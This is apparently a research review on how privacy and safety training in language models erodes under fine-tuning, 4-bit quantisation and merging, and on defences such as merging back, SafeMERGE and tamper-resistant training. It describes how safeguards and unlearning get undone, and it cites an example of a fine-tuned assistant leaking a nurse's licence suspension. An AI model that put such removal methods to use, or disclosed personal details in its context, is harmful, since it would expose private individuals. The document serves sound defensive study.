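GPT-4o-mini wrote two replies for each of the 3,000 tasks, which were meant to be equally useful. In the cautious version, the assistant asks before it looks in other files or emails. In the proactive version, it decides for itself what is relevant and uses it. In one printed example, a user asks about their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name and the time, but in the proactive one the assistant adds that it noticed the user's back pain and found some articles about it.

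The table gives the percentage of PrivacyLens scenarios in which each model rejected the disclosure.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After proactive version | After cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

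Goel and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% with the proactive version. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50%. They put the drop for the cautious version at under 1.5%, but their own scores show an average loss of about 7.5%, with three of the six models losing between 14% and 17% of their accuracy.

The proactive data was also arguably less benign than the paper claims. Goel and colleagues say that it contains no explicit privacy violations. Yet they told GPT-4o-mini to write a reply that crosses boundaries, called that reply "degraded", and required a note of which norm it violated. The replies had to look professional and avoid sensitive identifiers, so a developer skimming the data would probably see nothing wrong. Even so, the experiment shows the effect of training a model on mild overreach, which is a narrower finding than showing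 that good data causes damage.

### What a score of 1.6% means

In this test, the model answers yes or no to whether it is acceptable to include a certain person's information in a certain message, and only "no" counts as correct. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 1.6% isn't guessing. A model that approved every disclosure would score zero, and one that refused them all, including the message to Ruth Calder's doctor, would score 100%.

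The collapse could therefore mean that the models became worse at judging which disclosures are appropriate, or that they became more likely to say yes regardless of the scenario. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no scenarios in which sharing is right. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) uses a better design for this purpose, with 100 scenarios where the model should share and 100 where it shouldn't.

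Answering a question about a message is also different from writing one. PrivacyLens itself became known for showing that models leak information in their actions that they say they should withhold. CIMemories comes closer to behaviour because the model writes the whole message, and there the average relative drop was much smaller, at 15%. (Goel and colleagues give absolute scores only for PrivacyLens.)

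One of those messages is a nurse's note asking her team lead for a different project. Her stored memories include the suspension of her licence. The original GPT-4.1 gave changes in her work schedule as the reason for the request, but the proactively trained version leaked the suspension by mentioning "the licensing situation". Of GPT-4.1's leaks overall, 74% involved stored details that the task didn't need, most often a home address, and the other 26% gave too much medical or legal detail to a suitable recipient.

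The CIMemories figure also has weaknesses. It comes from 100 scenarios, and one small model, GPT-5-nano, both labelled which facts were private and judged whether a message revealed them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels were missing from the benchmark's public release, which makes results hard to reproduce. Two people agreed with each other on 93% of the 30 messages they checked, but Goel and colleagues say only that the automatic judge agreed with people in most cases.

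### Ordinary datasets

The real datasets better represent what a released model will be fine-tuned on. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples each of emotional conversations, customer support chats and school mathematics. In separate tests, they added invented user profiles to the emotional conversations and fine-tuned on Python code full of statements that print or log internal variables. The table gives the relative drop in PrivacyLens accuracy, in per cent.

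| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, with demographic profiles | 33.3 | 22.1 |
| The same, with demographic and financial profiles | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Customer support | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Code with debugging statements | 20.2 | 18.8 |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics caused a drop of only 1.7%, so fine-tuning does not always cause a large drop. If the drops from fine-tuning on emotional conversations are applied to the earlier scores, GPT-4o-mini would fall from 84% to about 64% and GPT-4.1-mini from 96% to about 76%. These drops are serious, but much smaller than the near-total failures after fine-tuning on proactive office tasks.

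GPT-4.1-mini lost 14% even after training on the cautious office replies, which were supposed to be harmless, and 19% after training on customer support data. Some of the effect that seems to come from a particular kind of data may therefore be one that many kinds of conversational training have on this model.

The evidence about personal data is mixed. Adding demographic profiles clearly worsened the damage in GPT-4o-mini, but adding financial details as well lessened it, and in GPT-4.1-mini the whole effect was under four points. These results make it plausible, but do not establish, that exposure to personal details alone weakens a model's boundaries.

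The debugging result is the most surprising, since the code doesn't involve people. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model trained to print every variable comes to treat everything in its context as fit to show. They don't report fine-tuning on the same code without the extra print statements, which they would need to do to support this explanation. The team in the example that wants its assistant to write scripts has the same practical worry whichever part of the code is responsible.

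The usual checks would have missed this damage, because a model can refuse to help a criminal and still tell an employer about somebody's migraines. After models were trained on emotional conversations or customer support, their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a test of common sense held steady or rose.

### Are privacy features unusually fragile?

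Goel and colleagues think fine-tuning does damage this judgement, based on what they found inside Llama-3-8B after the proactive training. They first translated the model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of its answer, using 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. In the original model, the predictions favoured neither refusal nor disclosure through the early layers and settled on refusal near the end. In the fine-tuned model, they stayed neutral for longer and then leaned towards disclosure.

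They then compared directions. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the internal states $h^\ell$ over privacy-preserving answers and over leaky ones, and subtracted:

$$v^\ell=\operatorname{mean}\,h^\ell(\text{safe})-\operatorname{mean}\,h^\ell(\text{leaky})$$

A cosine similarity near 1 between this direction before and after fine-tuning means that fine-tuning barely changed it. The similarity stayed near 1 at every layer for common sense, but for privacy it fell sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the final layer, where the direction had largely reversed.

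This shows that the change was selective, but not that privacy is especially fragile. The training data rewarded acting without permission and did not push against common sense, so any feature that the data did push against might have moved just as far. Comparing privacy with another social norm under equal pressure would be a better test. The last layer also feeds directly into the model's choice of words, so a reversal there may largely reflect the changed answers. The analysis covers only one model, which Goel and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, whereas the GPT models had one.

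Wang and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a single direction. In four models, they found that information about privacy norms is indeed mainly in the upper layers, but it is spread over several dimensions. On an established set of privacy scenarios, the main direction alone separated appropriate from inappropriate information flows with an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance, while three directions together reached 0.77.

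They also found that a model can represent a norm and still break it. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of their role-play scenarios, although a simple classifier could predict from its internal state which information flows were appropriate. Fine-tuning might likewise leave the knowledge in place and change only whether the model acts on it. One of Goel's experiments tentatively supports this. Models trained to be proactive only when a prompt began with a certain tag kept their normal privacy judgement on prompts without the tag. But those models were also trained on the cautious behaviour, so the result may not hold for a model trained only on proactive replies.

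### Which training examples do the damage

Goel and colleagues also used the privacy direction to score individual training examples. An example's score is the dot product of the model's internal state on that example with $v^\ell$, so a strongly negative score suggests that the example pushes the model towards disclosure. The most negative examples tended to be personal. In one, a user describes feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train and the assistant says it likes its own space too. Brisk exchanges about a faulty watch display scored closer to zero. However, one of the most negative examples they print, a customer's complaint about misdelivered parcels, doesn't fit this pattern.

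Removing the worst-scoring tenth of the emotional conversations cut the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1-mini. This is the best evidence that the direction measures something real, because the direction predicted which data would hurt two other models. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison run that removed a random tenth.

### A related result with different training data

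There seems to be no direct replication, but a separate group found a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is the right advice, such as publishing research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about settings where that advice is wrong, such as a mobile app that handles user data. They did the same for gender, training on advice about breeding animals by sex and testing with questions about fairness between people. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model scored as clearly misaligned.

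| Model | Privacy, before | Privacy, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 11.9 | 0.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 28.2 | 3.4 | 51.1 |

The training data here is more plausibly benign, because each answer suits its own setting and the researchers removed the few that a judge model flagged. After fine-tuning on the privacy version, misaligned answers stayed below 4% on three broader tests, which is consistent with Goel's finding that general checks don't detect the problem. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help.

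The gender results are evidence against privacy being uniquely fragile, because the gender norm weakened more than the privacy norm in every model. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the sizes of the two effects are only roughly comparable. Bakman and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that the original model represents questions about research data and app data similarly, so training that changes its response to one also changes its response to the other. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the cause.

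The study supports the claim that fine-tuning can spread a habit into the wrong setting, but its models were giving advice about other people's data. It didn't test whether an assistant leaks information from its own context.

### Models trained for contextual privacy

Developers can train this judgement directly with reinforcement learning or DPO. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes such a model again to see whether the judgement lasts. Goel and colleagues list DPO and reinforcement learning among the kinds of further training they didn't test.

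Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had models reason about each personal detail before writing a message, then scored the message by keywords:

$$R=\frac{\text{required keywords present}}{\text{all required keywords}}-\frac{\text{restricted keywords present}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

A note to Ruth Calder's doctor that contained both required details and one of four restricted ones would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A refusal to write anything useful scores about zero, so the model can't do well by withholding everything. On PrivacyLens, this time with the model writing the message, the share of helpful answers that leaked fell from 52.4% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.1% to 29.6% for Mistral 7B.

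In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a team of models that draft, check and rewrite a message. Any leak makes the score negative, however helpful the message is, and the scores determine which answers are preferred or rejected. In one arrangement of the team, the average leak rate fell from 8.8% to 4.2%. The share of cases in which at least one of ten sampled answers leaked fell proportionally less, from 41.4% to 27.3%. The paper's headline reduction of 12.32 points is relative to a rival defence that filters information at run time, not the untrained model.

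Both methods depend on a language model to list the sensitive items. A message that hints at "the licensing situation" could escape a keyword check for "suspension". *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people and used them to guide scoring during reinforcement learning. Pairs of these people agreed only 78% of the time on whether an answer leaked sensitive information, so some of the "errors" in any such test are cases where people disagree.

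This training may not last. Lan and colleagues trained on 590 scenarios, about a fifth of the number of office-task examples that undid the GPT models' caution. If Ji's group is right that further training first erases what a model learned from its smallest dataset, a few thousand customer support chats could be enough to reverse the privacy training. But that theory is based on supervised fine-tuning, and a model that has learned to reason through each disclosure might retain its judgement better, provided later training doesn't teach it to skip the reasoning.

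## Does quantising the model bring withheld data back?

Quantising a model to 4 bits can bring back much of what earlier training suppressed, while quantising it to 8 bits usually changes little. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from work on unlearning methods, including one that uses half of the DPO loss. One experiment used models trained to say that they didn't know the answer.

In the example, someone downloads the company's model and rounds its weights to run it on a laptop. Rounding uses no training data, so it can't add Ruth Calder's address to the model. If the laptop version outputs the address, the released model already contained it.

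### How rounding can erase a small change

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest available value. If these values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they are 0.133 apart with four bits (16 values) and 0.0078 apart with eight bits (256 values).

Suppose the privacy training moved one weight from 0.302 to 0.307. At 4 bits, both numbers round to 0.333, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the first rounds to 0.302 and the second to 0.310, so a change remains. If the weights are spread evenly between the available values, the share that a change of size $\delta$ moves to a different value, with a step of $\Delta$, is:

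$$\text{share moved}=\min\left(1,\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}\right)$$

Changing each weight by 0.005 therefore alters the rounded value of about 4% of weights at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. Earlier training that moved a weight by 0.3 would survive rounding at either precision. In practice, quantisation programs set the step separately for each block of weights, based on the largest weight in the block.

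In *QUAIL* (2026), more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. Somewhat less of the update is lost than that figure suggests, because any weight that does change moves by a full quantisation step. In the example above, 4% of the weights move by 0.133, so the average change is still about 0.005. An update that shifts many weights in a coordinated way could therefore partly survive rounding, with added noise.

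### Negative Preference Optimization before and after rounding

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) gave the first thorough demonstration of the problem. Of the methods tested, NPO, which is the rejected-answer half of DPO, is the most similar to preference-based privacy training.

With $r$ for the change in the unwanted answer's log-probability since training began, the gradient of the NPO loss is:

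$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=2\,\sigma(\beta r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

At the start, $r$ is 0 and the factor in front is 1, so NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor falls to 0.54 when $r$ reaches −10 and to 0.013 at −50. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) explain in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that gradient ascent has no such shrinking factor and can soon damage the rest of the model. The shrinking factor also limits how far the weights move, which may leave the change small enough for quantisation to round away.

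NPO alone can still ruin a model, so developers usually add a second loss on text the model should keep. This can be the ordinary training loss or a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on that text.

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark with models that have memorised BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The tester supplies the start of a passage and uses ROUGE-L to score how closely the model's continuation matches the original. Higher scores mean more memorised text.

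| Model | News, full precision | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with ordinary training on kept text | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
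| Never trained on the text | 20.8 | not reported | 18.5 | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The first row shows how the same rounding affects NPO with ordinary training, which has no safeguard against it. The gap between the two models on News fell from 58.1 points at full precision to 1.0 at 4 bits. On Books it fell from 99.4 points to 19.3, so about a fifth of the protection remained. A later table in the same paper gives somewhat higher full-precision scores for the two constrained methods on Books, but the same 4-bit scores.

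NPO alone kept more of its effect, but only because it had damaged the model so badly that the model scored zero on questions about the news articles it was supposed to retain. After 4-bit rounding, the model scored 27.9 on those questions, which is hard to explain unless rounding undid part of the training.

The problem also occurs with GPTQ and AWQ, which improve on simple rounding by using sample text to reduce errors. On News, NPO with ordinary training scored 30.1 with GPTQ and 29.4 with AWQ, close to the 33.2 in the table.

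Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that tried to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give lower figures for News, 13% and 54%. However, their scores for these methods match Zhang's to the decimal, so they don't look like an independent replication. The 54% is also measured against the full-precision original model, and the same scores give 92% when measured against the 4-bit original.

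### Why did the memorised text survive?

If rounding erases small changes to the weights, it should also have erased much of the memorised text. The benchmark's models learned the articles and novels by fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. On News, quantisation cut the original model's lead over a model that never saw the articles from 37.6 points to 15.7, but on Books the original model kept 84% of its lead. Learning the novels may have moved the weights further than unlearning them, since it involved more text.

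Wang and colleagues propose another reason. Rounding adds a small error $\varepsilon$ to almost every weight, including those that unlearning hardly changed. The effect on a loss is approximately:

$$\mathcal{L}(W+\varepsilon)\approx\mathcal{L}(W)+g^\top\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss at the current weights and $H$ describes its curvature. In plots of the losses around an unlearned model, the loss for forgetting rose steeply in the directions tried, while the loss for kept knowledge was much flatter. The same error would therefore harm the forgetting more than the kept knowledge.

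The published scores fit both accounts, which imply different risks for a company. If rounding maps the weights back to the original model's values, the risk is specific to quantisation. If the forgetting depends on a narrow region of weights, a merge or harmless fine-tuning could also move the weights out of that region.

### Tests in which less came back

Fan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the material and the method. On Books, the NPO model's score on questions about the novels rose from 2.10 at full precision to 30.30 at 4 bits. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the NPO model answered 28% of the questions correctly at every precision.

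That second result is less reassuring than it looks. The questions offered four choices, so 28% is close to guessing, but a model that does badly on multiple choice can still reveal what it knows in a written answer. NPO had also damaged this model, which scored 46% on general knowledge, compared with 60% for a model treated with another unlearning method. A large, damaging change to the weights is more likely to survive rounding than a smaller, less damaging one.

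The other method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. On Books, the model's score on that material fell from 24.44 to 8.16 at 4 bits, and its score on the material it should have kept fell from 59.55 to 25.84. Rounding had damaged the model's knowledge generally, so the first drop doesn't show better forgetting.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 150 unlearned models with NF4, a common 4-bit format. Even with models that had lost too much general ability excluded, quantisation lowered extraction strength and ROUGE in many of the rest. Quantisation can evidently make forgotten text harder to extract as well as easier.

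### Models trained to refuse

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the company's situation, using a benchmark about 200 famous people. For the refusal training, they had the model write questions about a person, replaced its answers with "I do not know the answer", and fine-tuned it on the result. The table gives scores for how much the models revealed, first at full precision and then at 4 bits. The adversarial questions try to get around the training.

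| Training | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 → 64.6 | 27.6 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 68.6 |
| NPO | 46.2 → 48.9 | 36.1 → 42.7 | 31.8 → 44.0 |
| Refusal training | 76.6 → 66.6 | 25.7 → 47.3 | 34.2 → 66.9 |

At full precision, refusal training worked well against questions but hardly affected the fill-in-the-blank test, which suggests the model still had the facts. At 4 bits, refusal training kept 57% of its original reduction on direct questions and only 25% on adversarial ones, while NPO kept 84% and 73%. True retention may be lower for both, because rounding may also have lowered the untrained model's 4-bit scores, which the researchers don't report. The drop from 76.6 to 66.6 is probably damage from rounding, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

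DPO combines elements of NPO and refusal training. This experiment gives some reason to hope that the part it shares with NPO helps it hold up better under quantisation than refusal training alone, although NPO did far worse on the news articles and novels.

### Methods designed to survive rounding

Most proposed remedies make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model with the strongest gradients on the unwanted text. This lowered the 4-bit score on News from 33.2 to 21.1 for NPO with ordinary training on kept text, close to the score of a model that never saw the articles. The score for kept knowledge also fell, from 48.2 to 32.0.

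Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and updated only selected layers. Their forgetting score was almost the same, at 21.8, and the model kept more of its other knowledge, scoring 37.2. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) also confine changes to a few layers and report less residual memorisation than competing methods at both 8 and 4 bits.

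Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained LoRA matrices at learning rates of 0.0001 or more and added them to the weights before quantising. On Books, this raised the 4-bit score for kept knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 for NPO with ordinary training. For gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions, it moved a membership-leakage measure, ideally zero, from −25.68 to −5.86.

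Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* by altering the model's internal state while it answers, without changing the weights. They report that this still works after 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation. But the unwanted content stays in the weights, and someone who downloads the model could leave the safeguard out, as they could with a system prompt.

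### What carries over to DPO and KTO

The worry about small changes applies to DPO, which worked by making many tiny changes in the toxicity studies. Szep's group also had to keep its learning rate below 0.000005, under half the rate in Zhang's unlearning experiments. With the optimisers that most fine-tuning uses, one step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. A thousand steps at 0.000005 would therefore move a weight by at most about 0.005, even if every step pushed it the same way.

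KTO's higher learning rates might make its changes to the weights large enough to survive quantisation more often. Privacy training with LoRA might have the same advantage. Neither follows from the unlearning results alone, because the size of the final change also depends on the number of steps and the strength of the gradient.

Learning to refuse also differs from learning to forget because privacy pairs can teach one general habit of declining, while NPO has to lower the probability of many separate passages. If that habit depends on a coordinated shift across many weights, the rounding errors may partly cancel and leave it working. The experiment with famous people shows that this isn't guaranteed.

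Rounding to 4 bits might weaken the company's model's memory of the address too. The model learned the address by fine-tuning, as the benchmark's models learned the news articles, and 4-bit rounding removed more than half of those models' lead in reproducing the articles. But an email address built from Ruth Calder's name would be easier to reproduce from a weakened memory than a long passage of news.

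The company can test quantisation before release, which it can't do for a merge it doesn't know about. It can convert the protected and unprotected copies to the common 4-bit formats and compare how many addresses each outputs.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, often the smallest ones. Fan and colleagues list pruning among the changes that can restore forgotten content, but the compression method they tested was quantisation.

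Pruning would affect a small protective change differently from rounding. Removing the smallest weights would fully preserve a change DPO made by moving a weight from 0.302 to 0.307, but would probably erase one it made by moving a weight from 0.004 to 0.009. The loss of protection therefore depends on whether the privacy training acted mainly through small weights, and a model that passes a privacy test after 4-bit quantisation could still fail it after pruning.

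## What makes the protection last longer?

Protection lasts longest when the model never learns the personal data. Removing the data before training achieves this. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, and later merging, fine-tuning or compression can't weaken that limit unless someone uses the protected records again. Other methods try to preserve a model's trained behaviour through such changes. They have preserved refusals of harmful requests, but nobody seems to have tested them on privacy training by DPO or KTO.

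### Merging the fine-tuned model back

The method that asks least of the person changing the model comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained chat model on a new task, then averaged the result with the model they had started from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

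This keeps the original model at full strength and applies only a fraction $\lambda$ of the change. In the example, a team that fine-tunes the company's model on support chats could do this without knowing about Ruth Calder, because it already has the model it downloaded.

In the earlier illustration, the downloaded model had a margin of +2 for withholding her address. Suppose fine-tuning on the support chats lowers it by 3, to −1. If effects add linearly, merging the fine-tuned model with the downloaded one at $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the margin to +0.5. But the downloaded model has also memorized the address, so the merge restores any of that memorization that fine-tuning had weakened.

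Farn and colleagues tested the method on reasoning, medical advice, coding and the use of software tools, with chat models from three families. Fine-tuning made every model comply with more harmful requests. Merging often brought compliance close to its original level while the task score held or improved. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, helped only slightly. Merging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama-3-8B had lost, so it seems to preserve the original model's behaviour in general. This is a reason to hope that merging would also preserve the effect of training a model to withhold addresses.

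### Choosing which layers to merge

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have drifted from safe behaviour. For each layer, they subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one, which gives a matrix $V$ of safety-related changes. They then project the layer's fine-tuning change, $\Delta W_f$, onto the directions in $V$ and measure how closely the projection matches the change itself:

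$$\rho=\cos\left(\Delta W_f,\;\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert}\Delta W_f\right)$$

If a layer's $\rho$ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method blends that layer with the same layer of a "safe" model fine-tuned on up to 2,500 examples of harmful requests and safe replies. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

They also tested the simpler method of merging back, and a third that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table gives their results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of mathematics problems solved, and the second is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

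| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged back | Safety examples mixed in | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

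Merging back did well on the first three models. On Qwen2.5 it removed about half of both the increase in unsafe replies and the gain in mathematics, as one would expect from a method that simply shrinks the whole change.

SafeMERGE kept the gains in mathematics and left three of the four models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Preserving the original safety training couldn't make them safer than before, so the extra safety must come from the safe model's training, which means SafeMERGE partly adds new alignment.

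It's also unclear why SafeMERGE's test for drift works. It treats changes outside the safety directions as dangerous, whereas the repair for skill merges by Ma's group removes the part of a change that lies along those directions. In that group's tests, overlap alone didn't separate harmless partners from harmful ones. Still, direction matters more than size. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far they had moved, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1%.

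The safety scores concern harmful requests, not personal data. A privacy version would require the company's model from before DPO to calculate $V$, and a set of privacy examples to train the safe model. Only the company could do this, as with the repair by Ma's group.

### Penalising changes to alignment

In SafeMERGE, somebody has to repair a model after fine-tuning. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, instead build the protection into the merge. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an aligned model and looks for the change $\delta$ to its weights that minimises:

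$$\sum_k\lambda_k\lVert\delta-\Delta_k\rVert_G^2+\lambda_{\text{align}}\lVert P_A\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2+\lambda_{\text{bud}}\left[\max(0,\,A_{\min}-A)\right]^2$$

The first term pulls the merged model towards the specialist models. Here, $\Delta_k$ is the difference between specialist $k$ and the aligned model. The second term penalises movement in the directions that most affect alignment, which $P_A$ picks out. The third adds a penalty if an alignment score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum.

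The subscripts $G$ and $F_A$ denote Fisher matrices, which measure how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in each direction. In a small example from the paper, one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another has 1. The merge penalizes a one-unit move nine times as heavily in the first direction as in the second, so it makes most of its changes where they disturb the predictions least.

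This could suit the company better than plain averaging. The public coding model never had the privacy training, so its difference from the company's model includes the removal of that training. A penalty on the right directions would block that part of the difference while still allowing the merge to add the coding skill.

Roy and colleagues report that their method produced better alignment than several other merging methods across five model families, and that it matched or exceeded the best specialist's task performance. One of their alignment measures is the score $A$, which the method is designed to protect, so the design partly explains any improvement in that score. The toxicity scores and a judge model's ratings are more independent evidence. None of these measures tests whether a model would disclose an address. Finding the privacy-related directions would again require examples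 of what the model should withhold.

### Repeating the preference training

A team could also run DPO or KTO again after each change. This doesn't depend on protection from the first round surviving, and it works the same way whether the change was a merge, more fine-tuning or both. But someone has to know that the model needs it, do it every time, and have suitable data.

Farn and colleagues point out that developers rarely release their safety data, so others use language models to generate substitutes, which may be of lower quality and may shift the model's alignment. Preference pairs for privacy training are even harder to share because they can contain the private information the model is meant to protect.

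If privacy training mostly teaches a general habit of declining, a second team might be able to restore that habit using invented people and addresses, without seeing the company's records. The closest evidence comes from the safety examples in the table above, which were public data rather than the data the models' developers had used. They reduced unsafe replies on all four models, but in the same study they barely helped Llama-2 after fine-tuning on medical questions, where unsafe replies fell from 12.5% to 12.2%.

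The second round of DPO would also have a different reference model, normally the merged or fine-tuned one. If that model gives out the address readily, the same settings and amount of training might not stop it, so the company would have to measure disclosure again with real addresses.

### Training against tampering

Instead of repairing the model after each change, a developer can try to train a safeguard that is hard to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR. During training, they repeatedly simulate somebody fine-tuning the model to remove the safeguard, then adjust the original weights so that the safeguard would have held. In simplified form, the training minimises:

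$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+w\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safeguard}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\right]$$

The first term preserves the model's useful abilities. The second, weighted by $w$, is the safeguard's average failure after a simulated attack. Unlike ordinary DPO, which evaluates only the current model, this loss also depends on how the model behaves after someone modifies it.

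Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to safeguard hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They attacked the biology safeguard with 26 kinds of fine-tuning and the other two with 24 each. Most of the attacks removed the older safeguards used for comparison, while TAR withstood a wide range of them. They say that TAR can hold after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. However, it was less reliable against methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. This is a serious gap because LoRA is so widely used.

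In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and one other safeguard as case studies of how durability tests can go wrong. They warn against relying too heavily on such safeguards in their current state. Someone with the weights can choose any data, learning rate or training method, so a safeguard that survives a fixed list of attacks may fail against a slightly different attack.

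More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the field's evaluations because studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It introduces a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with added defences. This should make defences easier to compare, but the paper covers safety in general rather than privacy specifically.

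The company faces an easier problem than Tamirisa's group did, since most people who change its model aren't trying to extract addresses. It could simulate merging the model with coding models, fine-tuning it on office data and rounding its weights to 4 bits, then train it to keep withholding addresses after all of these changes. Nobody seems to have tried this for personal data. TAR's results suggest that the protection would hold best against the changes the company had simulated. Unlearning methods designed to survive quantisation have a similar limitation, because they prepare the model only for that change.

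### Removing the data before training

All the methods so far leave Ruth Calder's address in the weights. If the company had deleted it from the records before fine-tuning, the model wouldn't have learned it, so merging with a harmless model, training on Python code or rounding the weights couldn't reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies the same idea to safety by filtering pre-training data to make open models more resistant to tampering.

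The company can still do this after the mistake. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so it could go back to the original open model and fine-tune that on cleaned records, instead of trying to suppress the address in its current model.

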